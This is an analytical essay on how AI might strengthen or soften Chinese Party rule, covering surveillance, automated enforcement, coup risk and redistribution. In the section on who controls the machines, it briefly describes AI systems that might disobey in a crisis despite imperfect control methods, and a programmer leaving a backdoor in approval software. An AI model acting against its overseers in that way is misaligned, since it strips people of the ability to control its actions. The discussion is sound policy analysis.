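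In one version, the effect of favorable weather (b₂) was 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect by 0.23 (b₃), or a quarter, to 0.69. The reduction was more than half where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference.

AI that banks, hospitals and schools bought had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect local governments that are good with technology. But prefectures did not get police AI at random, and those that bought more may have changed their policing in other ways. The estimate of b₃ is also not very precise. It was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions and only at the 10% level in the other two. The study is decent evidence that facial recognition reduced unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

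Police recruitment fell and shifted toward desk officers a year after departments bought AI. These results cover only new recruits, so a department could hire fewer people and still grow. Facial recognition seems to have reduced street work and added some office work.

### Reading, writing and reviewing

Language models could take over some of that office work. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a choice governments face with any automated alarm. If the system acts by itself, its mistakes lead to wrongful punishments across the country. If a person has to check each alarm, the alarms pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

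If a system scanned all 1.4 billion people in China and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 14 million false alarms, or 140 for each domestic security agent. If a language model then read the messages and records behind each alarm and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 700,000 would be left, or a manageable seven per agent. But the model might repeat the first system's mistakes if both relied on the same misleading data, and it might also dismiss alarms about real opponents.

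The Chinese state has not removed people from this work. Its rules for AI services require human review of politically sensitive functions. AI has taken over more of the political paperwork. A former organizer for the Communist Youth League told ChinaTalk that by late 2025 DeepSeek was drafting over four fifths of the organizer's speeches and meeting summaries. AI can do this writing well because much of it restates approved phrases, and the Party's control depends little on whether anyone reads it.

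### Amodei's claim about human enforcers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a major limit on today's autocracies is that they need people to do the enforcing, and many people will refuse to be cruel beyond a certain point. He thinks autocracies with powerful AI would not face this limit. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones following every citizen, and AI that reads all electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger and wants the United States to stop selling it chips and chipmaking tools. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so he has a business interest in that recommendation.

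As early as 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argued that a leader who could automate oppression would no longer need a large police force or militia, or have to share wealth with one.

Dictatorships have sometimes fallen because their security forces were reluctant to use violence. In October 1989 East German security forces did not fire on about 70,000 marchers in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. But rulers have often found enough people willing to do terrible things, such as the guards who ran the detention camps in Xinjiang. When millions of Iranians protested in January 2026, cameras and AI did not contain them, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. The foreign fighters had fewer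 ties to the crowd, which probably made them more willing to shoot.

Amodei is right that rulers are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, but this limit has not prevented extreme brutality. It restrains rulers mainly because they cannot be sure their forces will obey, and a refused order can end a regime. A cautious leader may make concessions rather than risk giving such an order. A leader with an automated force would not have that worry, but could also feel safe enough to use less force.

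### What would have to be automated

To escape this limit entirely, the Party would need machines at every stage of enforcement:

- Finding opponents is the most advanced part, at least when the police already know whom they are looking for.
- Judging them would be easy to automate in a system where courts answer to the Party, because AI could draft the charges and the verdict.
- Physical force varies a lot. Drones could break up a crowd long before robots could search an apartment, arrest someone without killing them and run a prison.
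- Someone or something would have to repair the machines, charge them and supply them with parts.

The limit would weaken well before all of this work was automated. If AI let China do the work of 2 million police with 100,000, it could pay each of them 20 times as much without raising its total wage bill. The Party could also keep only the most loyal twentieth of its officers. But each remaining officer would matter more, and 100,000 well-paid people could still refuse an order that threatened their own families.

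Replacing soldiers with AI would also remove one historical source of political rights. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that European rulers extended the vote partly because they needed many willing soldiers. Most laws that introduced universal suffrage in Europe came around the time of major wars. Chinese citizens have never received competitive elections in return for military service, so they have less to lose if AI replaces soldiers. But a government that did not need recruits would have less reason to keep young people healthy or to treat veterans well.

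Officials whose work depends on personal contact may be the last that AI replaces. Bob Chen told ChinaTalk that local officials spend their time meeting citizens and winning support for policies, while senior officials manage relations between agencies and levels of government. A village official may know which family is feuding with a developer, who wants a job for his son, and whose brother could calm him down. Much of this is never written down, so an AI has no record to learn it from. A visit from someone who can help or harm a family also has more effect than a message from a chatbot.

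This protection is weaker than it looks, because the Party could stop needing local officials' contact with residents even if no machine could replace it. Officials win residents over because the Party wants something from those residents, such as land for a road or patience during a lockdown. If machines produced the wealth and could clear the land by force, the Party would have less need to persuade people.

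### Who would control the machines

If the Party no longer depended on millions of police and soldiers, it would depend on the people who build, direct and maintain their replacements. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He raises this mostly as a danger to democracies, but it applies to autocrats too, because the leader might not be one of those people.

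With a human army, a coup is difficult for the same reason that repression is: it needs many people to cooperate. Any of them might also report the plot. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 12%. If three engineers could take control of an automated army, and each had the same 10% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody would is 73%.

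The leader could protect himself by having the software require several separate approvals before it acts, whereas a human general can order troops to move and hope they obey. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of refusing the leader's order and a 2% chance of being willing to use the force against him.

| Who has to agree | Chance that the leader's order fails | Chance that operators could take over |
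|---|---|---|
| One operator | 5% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 6% |
| All three | 14% | Under 0.001% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A force that acts when any two of its three operators agree is both more obedient and harder to steal than a force with one operator. This would ease the guardianship dilemma considerably. Von Knebel lists fewer coups among the ways AI could strengthen autocracies, and such rules are one way AI could reduce them.

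The calculation depends on the operators deciding independently. Three people who trained together or share a patron may all switch sides at once. The approvals also do not help if someone can bypass them by changing the software. A programmer could leave a backdoor, and a leader who did not understand the code would have to ask another programmer whether it was safe.

AI companies could also become a problem for the Party. Amodei, who runs an AI company, lists such companies among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power, because they control data centers and know best how to use the models. He notes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. The Party has great power over Chinese firms, but if one company supplied the models behind the police and the army, the Party could not shut it down without disabling both. Dividing the work between rival companies would avoid this,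 but the systems would be more complicated and more people would know how they work.

The AI systems might also fail to obey. Current methods for controlling their behavior are imperfect, and a model that has followed thousands of routine orders could still act differently in a crisis. A leader may hear about grumbling in the barracks or a hesitant general before soldiers disobey. A faulty model might give no such warning, and every drone running it could fail in the same way at the same time.

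A leader could therefore become much safer from the public without becoming safe from insiders. Protection from the public would still be valuable. Kling's *1984 finally has arrived* quotes a count of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests brought down ten, and 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed protest campaigns. Better control of crowds might not have saved the other 15, which fell in other ways.

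Insiders would have the best opportunity to take control when a leader died or became too ill to rule. Soldiers can decide for themselves which successor to follow, as the head of the leadership's guard unit did in 1976. An automated force would need instructions on whom to obey next, and whoever could change them could choose the next leader.

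## Whether a safer regime represses less

Suppose the Party solved these problems and its automated police and army stayed loyal. Nobody could overthrow it, and everyone would know this. The Party might then have much less reason to censor people or imprison them.

### The argument from reduced fear

A government that could fall to an uprising has to watch for the early stages of one. Since an uprising can grow out of a petition, a study group or a vigil, the government punishes people for things that are harmless in themselves. A government with AI could wait until people turned violent. If small drones could stop them before many people got hurt, the government would not have to control what people said or thought, and could ban only violent rebellion and ordinary crime. People could mock the general secretary, publish histories of 1989 and march through Beijing without endangering anyone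 in office.

Public knowledge that the regime is secure matters as much as the security itself. If everyone knew that a revolt would fail, few people would join one, and officials could watch a large march without worrying about it leading to a revolt. Nobody could vote the Party out, so the country would still not be free. But for most people, being able to speak, read and worship without fear would be a big improvement on the present.

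Even people who find this argument plausible concede that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, and that free speech may not be worth much when it cannot change anything.

Communist Eastern Europe provides a partial test. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, people across the region had good reason to expect the Soviet army to rescue a Communist government from its own citizens. János Kádár's government in Hungary executed more than 200 people and jailed thousands, but in 1963 it released most of its political prisoners, and Hungary became one of the more relaxed countries in the Soviet bloc. Czechoslovakia's leaders had the same protection after the Soviet invasion of 1968. They expelled more than 300,000 people from the party and spent the next twenty years forcing critics out of their jobs or imprisoning them. Security made it possible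 for Kádár to ease repression, but it did not lead Czechoslovakia's leaders to do so.

### When threats rise and fall

A lot of evidence supports threat-response theory. Davenport (2007), in *State Repression and Political Order*, reviewed about forty years of statistical research and reported that every study of the subject had found that governments repress more when people challenge them. He calls this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness". In most recent versions of the theory, leaders weigh the benefits of repression against its drawbacks, its chance of success and the other ways of keeping control. They would gain little from repression if no one challenged them.

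Chinese local governments behave much as the theory predicts. Beraja and colleagues found that they buy more facial recognition technology after unrest. Violent protests increase spending on digital surveillance more than peaceful ones do.

Comparisons between kinds of government also give some support to the prediction that a safer regime represses less. Several studies that Davenport reviews find that governments with a mixture of democratic and autocratic features repress the most, a pattern known as "more murder in the middle". Full autocracies repress more than full democracies but less than mixed governments, possibly because an established autocracy faces fewer challenges. Other studies find that the type of government makes no difference to repression until a country is very democratic.

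These studies mostly measure visible challenges, but a quiet population may just be frightened, and it could soon protest if the government stopped repressing it. Davenport also says it is unclear what leaders perceive as a threat, or how long a threat continues to affect them after it has passed. The American Communist Party was fairly tame between the 1930s and the 1960s, but the US government repressed it severely because of the party's beliefs and goals.

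Governments can also declare a threat before anyone has acted. Davenport (2015) argues in *Licensing Repression* that this gives leaders permission to go after opponents without the usual consequences, such as losing office. Even a very secure Party could declare a threat if it wanted to get rid of someone.

Repression also seems easier to start than to stop. Davenport and Appel (2023), in *The Death and Life of State Repression*, studied periods of severe repression between 1976 and 2006 and found that governments rarely changed course unless something disrupted the ruling group. Democratization did the most to reduce repression, while sanctions and international criticism did not help. In *Book Talk* (2022), an interview about the book, they explain that leaders may weigh the consequences at the beginning but then listen mainly to the people around them. AI would make such a group even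 harder to disrupt. However, the book's roughly 250 cases all involve large-scale violence, and a government might find everyday censorship easier to relax.

The most direct test of the prediction that safer regimes repress less had mixed results. *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (Ritter, 2014), which used data on all states from 1990 to 2004, found that leaders who were more secure in office were less likely to use repression, but used it more severely when they did. Suppose an insecure leader represses people in 20% of years with a severity of 2, and a secure leader does so in 10% of years with a severity of 6. The secure leader would repress people half as often but do more harm overall, averaging 0.6 a year compared with 0.4.

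Leaders can also feel threatened when they look safe to outsiders. In 2011, 133 people in the United Arab Emirates signed a petition for an elected parliament with real powers. Emirati citizens were among the richest people in the world, and there were no mass protests. But governments were falling elsewhere in the Arab world, and in 2013 a court convicted 69 people, including some of the signers, of plotting against the state.

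### Parties strong enough to hold elections

A confident regime might do more than tolerate speech. The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue that some ruling parties have introduced democracy because they were strong. A military government that holds free elections gives up power, but a ruling party can hold them and win. Slater and Wong (2012), in *Conceding and Thriving*, say that this usually takes three things:

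- The party is strong enough to expect a comfortable win, usually because it has run a capable state and made the country richer.
- It has received a clear sign that its best days are over, such as a poor election result, an economic crisis, a wave of protest or the loss of a foreign protector.
- Its leaders decide that democracy is the best way to keep governing.

Taiwan is their clearest case. The Kuomintang (KMT) ruled it under martial law from 1949 and presided over decades of rapid growth. The United States switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979, and in the early 1980s the KMT's dominance at the polls began to fade, even though it controlled the election rules. When opponents illegally founded the Democratic Progressive Party in 1986, President Chiang Ching-kuo did not have them arrested, and he lifted martial law the next year. The KMT won Taiwan's first direct presidential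 election in 1996. It lost the presidency in 2000 but has remained one of the two main parties.

Gammon (2023), in *Dictating democratisation*, reviews the book in which Slater and Wong developed this theory. He finds it compelling but points out that the same facts could also mean that the governments of Taiwan and South Korea were less free to choose than Slater and Wong suggest. By the time those governments gave way, protests had left them with a choice between reform and a crackdown that might have caused more unrest.

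Strength does not explain which regimes choose to make democratic concessions, either. Half of the book's twelve Asian cases made them from a position of strength. Singapore's ruling party has been strong, competent and popular for decades without taking that risk.

In Slater and Wong's view, the Chinese Communist Party was too weak to allow democracy in 1989. It had not yet made most people much better off, and it could not count on winning elections or keeping order. By 2013 they thought it was strong enough. *The Strength to Concede* (Slater and Wong 2013) lists China with Singapore and Malaysia as places whose ruling parties could do well under democracy. Slater and Wong also warned that the Party would find it hard to judge the right moment, because it holds no competitive elections that could reveal falling support. Gammon adds that under Xi Jinping the Party has become too good at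 suppressing dissent to get reliable signs of its own decline.

AI wealth would give the Party more of the strength that this theory requires, but it would also remove the signs of decline. A party whose income and power kept growing would have no reason to think its best days were over. China also has no foreign protector that could press it to change, as the United States pressed South Korea. The KMT accepted elections partly to stay in power when its old methods were becoming less effective. If the Party's methods kept improving, it would have little to gain from risking elections.

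### A model of threat and price

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows when less fear leads to less repression. A ruler chooses an amount of repression, r, to make this total as small as possible:

total cost = c × r + T × e^(−r)

Here c is the price of one unit of repression, including any damage to the economy. T is the loss the ruler would expect from opposition if there were no repression at all. The term e^(−r) means that each extra unit removes about 63% of the expected loss that remains. The ruler keeps adding repression until a little more would cost as much as it saved, which happens when c = T × e^(−r). So the best amount is:

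r = ln(T ÷ c), or zero if T is no greater than c

| Situation | T | c | Best r | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| Smaller threat, same price | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Smaller threat, much cheaper repression | 2 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 0.05 |
| Almost no threat, cheap repression | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

The second row shows the gentler prediction, in which the threat falls and everything else stays the same. In the third row the threat is just as small, but repression costs a twentieth as much, and the ruler uses more of it than at the start. The amount of repression depends only on the ratio of T to c, so if AI made repression 20 times cheaper, the threat would have to fall by more than a factor of 20 for the ruler to repress less than at the start.

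The last two rows look almost the same from outside, because the ruler expects to lose very little in either. In the third row, though, the ruler is safe because of repression. The argument from reduced fear applies only to the last row, where the ruler would be safe even if people could say and organize whatever they liked. That is possible if drones could defeat any uprising at the last minute. But if AI censorship were also cheap, a cautious ruler might use it as well as drones.

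AI wealth would also make power more valuable. Suppose T is the chance of losing power without repression, multiplied by what power is worth to the ruler. If the chance fell from 10% to 1% while the value of power rose from 100 to 1,000, T would still be 10. With c at 0.05, the ruler's best level of repression, r, would be 5.3, more than twice the starting amount. Repression would then disappear only if the chance of losing power without it were 1 in 20,000 or less.

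The model leaves out rulers who want control for its own sake. Suppose each unit of repression is worth 0.06 to a ruler who dislikes disorder or foreign ideas. When a unit costs 1, this preference raises r only from 2.30 to 2.36. When a unit costs 0.05, the ruler gains from every unit, whatever the threat, and would keep adding more until something outside the model stopped them. Cheaper repression therefore lets leaders act on preferences that were previously too expensive to act on.

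Some kinds of repression also cost more than others. AI could make blocking a message almost free long before it made running a prison cheap. A safer Party might then arrest fewer people but block far more messages, and observers who looked only at arrests could wrongly conclude that it was relaxing.

### What digital surveillance did to Chinese counties

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), the political scientist Xu Xu tests whether a Chinese government that knows more about its people treats them better. Xu starts with a ruler who faces a few radicals and many moderates, and assumes that a protest needs both. A ruler who cannot tell them apart can keep the moderates at home by giving everyone benefits, such as welfare and clinics, but one who can identify the radicals may prefer to arrest them and save the money.

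For example, suppose a ruler can prevent a protest by spending 10 units on benefits for everyone. Arresting the radicals takes only 2 units, but if the police fail to find them, the protest does 20 units of damage. If the police find them 30% of the time, the total loss from choosing arrests averages 16 units, so benefits are the better choice. If the police find them 90% of the time, the average loss is only 4 units. The ruler switches from benefits to arrests when the chance of finding the radicals passes 60%.

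To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added internet monitoring tools. If a petitioner on a watch list booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 prefectures won awards for finishing this phase by 2005, and about 280 others finished later.

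Xu used data on about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007 to compare how spending changed in those with and without a finished system. After 2005, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6% more in the counties with finished systems. That estimate could be too high if places that already spent a lot on security also finished sooner. The estimate was 3.6% when Xu controlled for each county's spending the year before, and 6.9% when Xu matched counties with similar earlier trends.

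The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in waves that finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. For this phase, Xu counted political prisoners, using 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US government database. Pilot counties detained about 0.095 more people per county each year than other counties did, compared with an average of 0.13. That is only about 60 extra known detentions a year across all the pilot counties, but it is a large proportional increase. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests were unusually common.

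Benefits for everyone grew more slowly at the same time. These are the differences for counties that had finished the first phase:

| Annual spending per county | Difference, million yuan |
|---|---|
| Security | +28.8 |
| Welfare | −30.7 |
| Agriculture | −9.9 |
| Education | −4.3 (not significant) |

The figures show only that spending on welfare and agriculture grew less than elsewhere, not that it fell. This shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so the counties were not just moving money from welfare and agriculture to security. After the second phase, pilot counties also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and harvested 4.7% less grain than expected, but the numbers of schoolchildren and welfare centers did not clearly change. The grain result is weaker evidence, because the pilot counties may have been losing farmland to cities faster.

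These findings are evidence against the idea that a better-informed government will be gentler. But the Chinese government still had opponents to find, and AI might eventually leave it with none. In 2017 the number of political prisoners in pilot counties fell back to the level in other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. If the first explanation is right, the number fell because earlier repression had worked.

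Later research by Xu suggests that surveillance can keep people out of politics without many arrests. According to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), he used experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, and found that digital surveillance discouraged people from taking part in politics. Because people hardly notice this surveillance, it can spread without much resistance.

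Xu limits his theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on rents, because governments with tight budgets have to choose between buying people off and arresting them. A Party with a huge AI income could do both, so benefits might not keep falling. It would still have reason to find and arrest organizers as long as they could cause trouble.

### Openings and crackdowns since 1956

The Party has loosened control out of confidence before. By 1956 it had won the civil war, taken over most private business and brought most farmers into collectives. Mao Zedong invited people to speak up under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom", and in the spring of 1957 students, professors and members of the small non-Communist parties did. Some of them attacked the Party's right to rule. Within about six weeks the leadership had turned on the critics, who had identified themselves by speaking up,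 and over the following year or so it labeled at least 550,000 people "rightists". Many lost their jobs or went to labor camps. Historians disagree about whether Mao had set a trap or had expected milder criticism.

The period since 1989 provides a longer test, as China has grown much richer in that time. Output per person in 2025 was around 15 times its 1989 level after inflation. Yang puts average growth since 1980 at 9% a year. The table uses official budget figures for police, courts and similar bodies, which are comparable only from 2007.

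| Year | GDP per person, dollars | Public security spending, billion yuan | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2,700 | 349 | 1.3% |
| 2012 | 6,300 | 711 | 1.3% |
| 2017 | 8,800 | 1,246 | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 12,700 | About 1,440 | 1.2% |

Security spending quadrupled in 15 years but stayed at about the same share of the economy. Some of the increase paid for higher wages. So the budget shows that the Party did not spend less on security as it got richer, but it doesn't show how harshly the Party repressed people.

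Civil liberties changed unevenly after 1989. The leaders who sent in the army that year feared that they would be next after the Communist governments of Eastern Europe. Their fear faded over the following two decades, and in 2008 The American Interest's *How China Is Ruled* observed that the Party's rule seemed never to have been more secure. Daily life also became freer. People could choose their jobs, move between cities and travel abroad, and from 2009 many of them argued about public affairs on Weibo. But the Party still jailed people who tried to organize, including the founders of an opposition party in 1998 and members of Falun Gong after it banned the movement in 1999.

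Repression grew over the next decade, when it should have eased further if security led to relaxation. In 2009 the Party sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison for helping to draft a call for democracy, and it tightened control much more after Xi took over in late 2012. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, consider growing surveillance and the suppression of civil rights the most important change in Chinese politics and society between then and 2020. Freedom House lowered China's freedom score from 15 out of 100 in its 2017 report to 9 in its 2021 report, and the score was still 9 in 2025. The order in February 2026 to remove posts that stir up "negative feelings" tightened control further.

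The prediction that a safer regime represses less fits the two decades after 1989 fairly well, but not the years since. A defender could reply that the Party was never as safe as it looked in 2008, and that its leaders knew this. That may be right, but then AI would lead them to repress less only if they believed it had made them secure.

### Why control tightened under Xi

Fear of losing power may explain why Xi tightened controls. He reportedly told officials in 2012 that the Soviet party had fallen partly because nobody was man enough to stand up and resist. The Arab uprisings of 2011 had just shown how quickly a long-lived government could collapse, and China's growth was slowing, from over 10% in 2010 to under 8% in 2012 and about 5% in 2025. But Xi's predecessors did not impose anything like the same controls when protests and similar disturbances rose about tenfold, by official counts,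 between 1993 and 2005.

**Ideology.** In April 2013 the Party told officials, in an internal paper known as Document No. 9, to resist constitutional democracy, an independent press, civil society and other ideas it treated as Western. Some later rules are hard to explain as defenses against revolt. In 2021, for example, regulators told broadcasters to keep "effeminate" men off the screen.

Facial recognition and automated censorship made it easier to monitor and censor nearly everyone, but they came too late to explain why the government began tightening control. In the summer of 2015, the authorities detained or questioned about 300 rights lawyers and activists, mostly through ordinary police work.

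Rivalry within the elite probably explains many of the purges and helps explain why Xi had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018. Bo Xilai, a popular regional leader who hoped to reach the top, fell from power in 2012, and Zhou Yongkang, a former head of domestic security, received a life sentence in 2015. Rivalry does much less to explain why police detained five young feminists in 2015 for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment.

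Fear and ideology probably started the change, and technology let it reach further into daily life. Fear and ideology are hard to tell apart because the Party's ideology treats any independent organization as a possible threat. Gammon describes a leadership so worried about losing power that it can no longer tell harmless civic groups from dangerous ones. Pei's *China: From Tiananmen to Neo-Stalinism* (2020) argues that nobody stopped Xi partly because the reforms after Mao never created enforceable limits on a new strongman.

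Of these explanations, only fear suggests that a more secure Party would relax, and only if its leaders feel safer when they are safer. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that they may not, because the more powerful a dictator is, the less people dare to tell him the truth, and the more reason he has to worry about what they are hiding. Repression can also stop plots early, so a dictator may be safer and still feel more afraid.

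### What a secure Party would still worry about

Even if drones could defeat any crowd, members of the elite could still fight over who commanded them. Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, in *Political repression in autocratic regimes*, criticize models in which a ruler has only one kind of opponent, because a real ruler has to resist revolutionaries while keeping the elite loyal. In China the two dangers have often arisen together. The large Tiananmen Square protests of April 1976 and April 1989 began as mourning for Zhou Enlai and Hu Yaobang respectively, leaders whom people associated with a better course than the one the Party was taking. Even if the public could never win by itself, a faction could use public support in a fight over the succession. A general secretary who worried about rivals would therefore have a reason to keep censoring praise for them.

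Foreign governments would also remain a danger, especially if they had powerful AI. They might steal Chinese models, sabotage data centers or recruit the engineers who ran them. China widened its definition of espionage in 2023, and its security ministry now asks ordinary people to watch for spies. If AI became the source of most wealth and military power, the government could see contact with foreigners as more dangerous than it does today, even if the public were content.

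Some officials gain from finding enemies. A security agency that reported no threats would have trouble defending its budget. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) points out that administrators outside the police and army carry out much of today's repression, and reviews research that finds security agents sometimes repress people for personal gain. Davenport and Loyle's *The States Must Be Crazy* examines how the US government pursued the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group, and traces persistent repression partly to the ethic of the agencies involved. AI could weaken this pressure to repress by replacing the officials. But if their successors, human or machine, had targets for the number of threats found, they would probably find enough to meet those targets.

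Leaders may also use repression for goals that have little to do with staying in power, such as assimilating religious and ethnic minorities or getting women to have more children. Sometimes they repress people simply because an opportunity arises. Ratner's *Opportunity Seizure* reports on research by Donald Grasse and colleagues, who argue that the usual theories miss such cases because they assume governments repress people only to crush or prevent dissent.

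AI might also make autocracies less secure. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI is becoming a form of power that neither law nor the state can control, and that authoritarian governments are as exposed to it as democracies. One of his examples is software agents that run on blockchains, hold their own money and have no single owner for a court to punish. He also thinks that as governments build AI into their basic work, they will come to depend on systems they cannot direct.

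Veitch's argument is legal theory and includes no measurements. He probably underestimates how much a government can do by controlling the electricity, chips and buildings, as the Party does at home. The Party has less control over agents running abroad, and cutting the electricity would help little once its own police depended on the same machines. If he is right, a Party that lost control of its AI would face a greater threat, and the model would then predict more repression. That would also count against the gentler prediction.

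### Tolerated and protected freedom

The argument that a Party with less to fear would repress less is about tolerated freedom, which people have only while the ruler chooses not to punish them for using it. Their freedom would be protected if someone else, such as a court, a parliament or an army that refuses orders, could stop the ruler from punishing them. A Party that nobody could overthrow might let people say what they liked, but nobody could force it to keep doing so.

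According to Davenport, statistical research suggests that limits on executive power do more to reduce killing, torture and political imprisonment than any other feature of democracy that researchers have examined separately.

Written promises are not enough to protect freedoms. When Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China, Beijing promised that the city would keep its freedoms until 2047. Hong Kong had independent judges, a lively press and a long habit of protest, but a committee of the National People's Congress in Beijing had the power to interpret the city's Basic Law. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. Within a year the newspaper Apple Daily had closed, and most of the leading opposition politicians were in jail, in exile or facing charges.

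Freedom that the Party merely tolerates can last a long time if leaders stay relaxed, but the risk of losing it adds up. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new leader, a foreign crisis or a scandal makes the Party change its mind, the freedom has a 60% chance of surviving ten years and a 21% chance of surviving thirty. The Party could restore it later, but people would have learned that they could be punished for having been open.

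AI would make tolerated speech riskier for the speaker. In 1957 the Party relied on colleagues, wall posters and meeting notes to work out who had said what. An AI system could store what people said during a tolerant decade and quickly identify the critics if a later leader wanted to punish them. People who expected this would speak carefully even while criticism was allowed, so they would lose some of the benefit of that tolerance even if no leader ever used the records.

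## Whether abundance would make the regime more generous

A ruler can take back generosity as easily as tolerance, but the case for expecting generosity is stronger because AI could make it very cheap. If output grew enough, the Party could give everyone a comfortable life for a few percent of national income. Even leaders who cared about or feared ordinary people only slightly might think this worth paying.

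### What a comfortable life would cost

The table shows the cost of paying every adult and child in China a fixed yearly income. It uses 2025 figures from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), which put the population at 1.405 billion and gross national income at 139.4 trillion yuan. The minimum pension is the only figure from 2026. The last column assumes that national income is ten times as high and prices are unchanged.

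| Income for each person | Yuan a year | Total cost, trillion yuan | Share of 2025 national income | Share at ten times the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rural pension | 1,956 | 2.7 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Average income of the poorest fifth | 10,150 | 14.3 | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Median income | 36,231 | 50.9 | 36.5% | 3.7% |
| Average income of the richest fifth | 103,778 | 145.8 | 104.6% | 10.5% |

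Paying everyone today's median income would currently cost more than the government's entire revenue. If the economy were ten times larger, the same payment would cost less than 4% of national income. The government could afford it only after very large growth. In the earlier example, where output only doubled, the payment would cost 18% of national income, but the government collected just 14%.

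If a mildly benevolent ruler were willing to spend 4% of national income on people who are of no use to the regime, that would provide about 4,000 yuan per person today. If national income were ten times as large, the same share would provide almost 40,000 yuan per person, more than today's median income.

A cautious ruler would make a similar calculation. Suppose that losing power would cost the ruler the whole of national income. Paying everyone the median would be worthwhile today only if it reduced the chance of losing power by more than 36 percentage points. In the larger economy, a reduction of 4 points would be enough. But caution would give the ruler no reason to be generous if nobody could overthrow them.

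Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, would let even the poor "live like kings", but they would not feel rich next to their neighbors. In an economy ten times larger, someone living on today's median income would have under 4% of national income per person and could not outbid anyone for a flat in central Shanghai.

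As the cost of helping people falls, the state's reasons to help them could weaken too, since healthy and educated citizens would no longer add much to output. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, answer that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to groups whose labor is worth little, especially the elderly. But most of those countries are democracies where the elderly vote, so the Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison for China.

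### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have long relied largely on oil income, which takes little work from their citizens to produce. All three provide citizens with free schooling and health care, help with housing, and many government jobs. About four fifths of employed Kuwaitis work for the state. So autocrats who don't need their citizens' labor can still treat them generously.

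Oil wealth has produced different kinds of politics. *The Wages of Oil* (2014), by the political scientist Michael Herb, compares Kuwait, whose parliament had 50 elected members and could remove individual ministers, with the UAE, whose federal council only gives advice. The UAE's rulers appoint half of the council's 40 members and choose who may vote for the rest. Both countries were extremely rich per citizen, and the book attributes much of the political difference to Iraq's claim to Kuwait. Kuwait's rulers shared power when the threat from Iraq made them need public support that oil money could not buy. When Iraq threatened Kuwait at independence in 1961, the emir agreed to an elected assembly to win the public's backing. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family promised to restore parliament in return for support.

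Herb also found that Kuwait's parliament affected how the country spent its money. Most Kuwaiti voters had state jobs, so their representatives pushed for better pay and benefits and took little interest in private business, which mainly employed foreigners. Dubai's rulers could build an economy around trade, tourism and property without asking their citizens. Kuwaitis had more say over how to share the oil money, but their economy diversified less than Dubai's.

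In January 2011 Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,600, and more than a year of free basic food. Protesters still forced their way into parliament that November over alleged corruption, and the prime minister resigned. The benefits have proved more secure than parliament, which a later emir suspended in May 2024 for up to four years.

Saudi Arabia responded to the Arab uprisings by both spending more on its citizens and tightening control over them, to guard against unrest at home. In February and March 2011, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending over several years. The total equaled roughly a fifth of a year's GDP, or nearly $7,000 per citizen. The plan included 500,000 homes, a minimum wage for citizens in state jobs and 60,000 new posts in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police. That March, the ministry also announced a ban on all demonstrations.

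Social life opened up later, under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Cinemas returned in 2018 and women were allowed to drive that year. In 2019 women over 21 gained the right to travel without a male guardian's permission. But political repression became harsher. Police arrested leading campaigners for women's rights weeks before the driving ban ended, and Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. In 2022 an appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years in prison for posts on Twitter. Later rulings reduced the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

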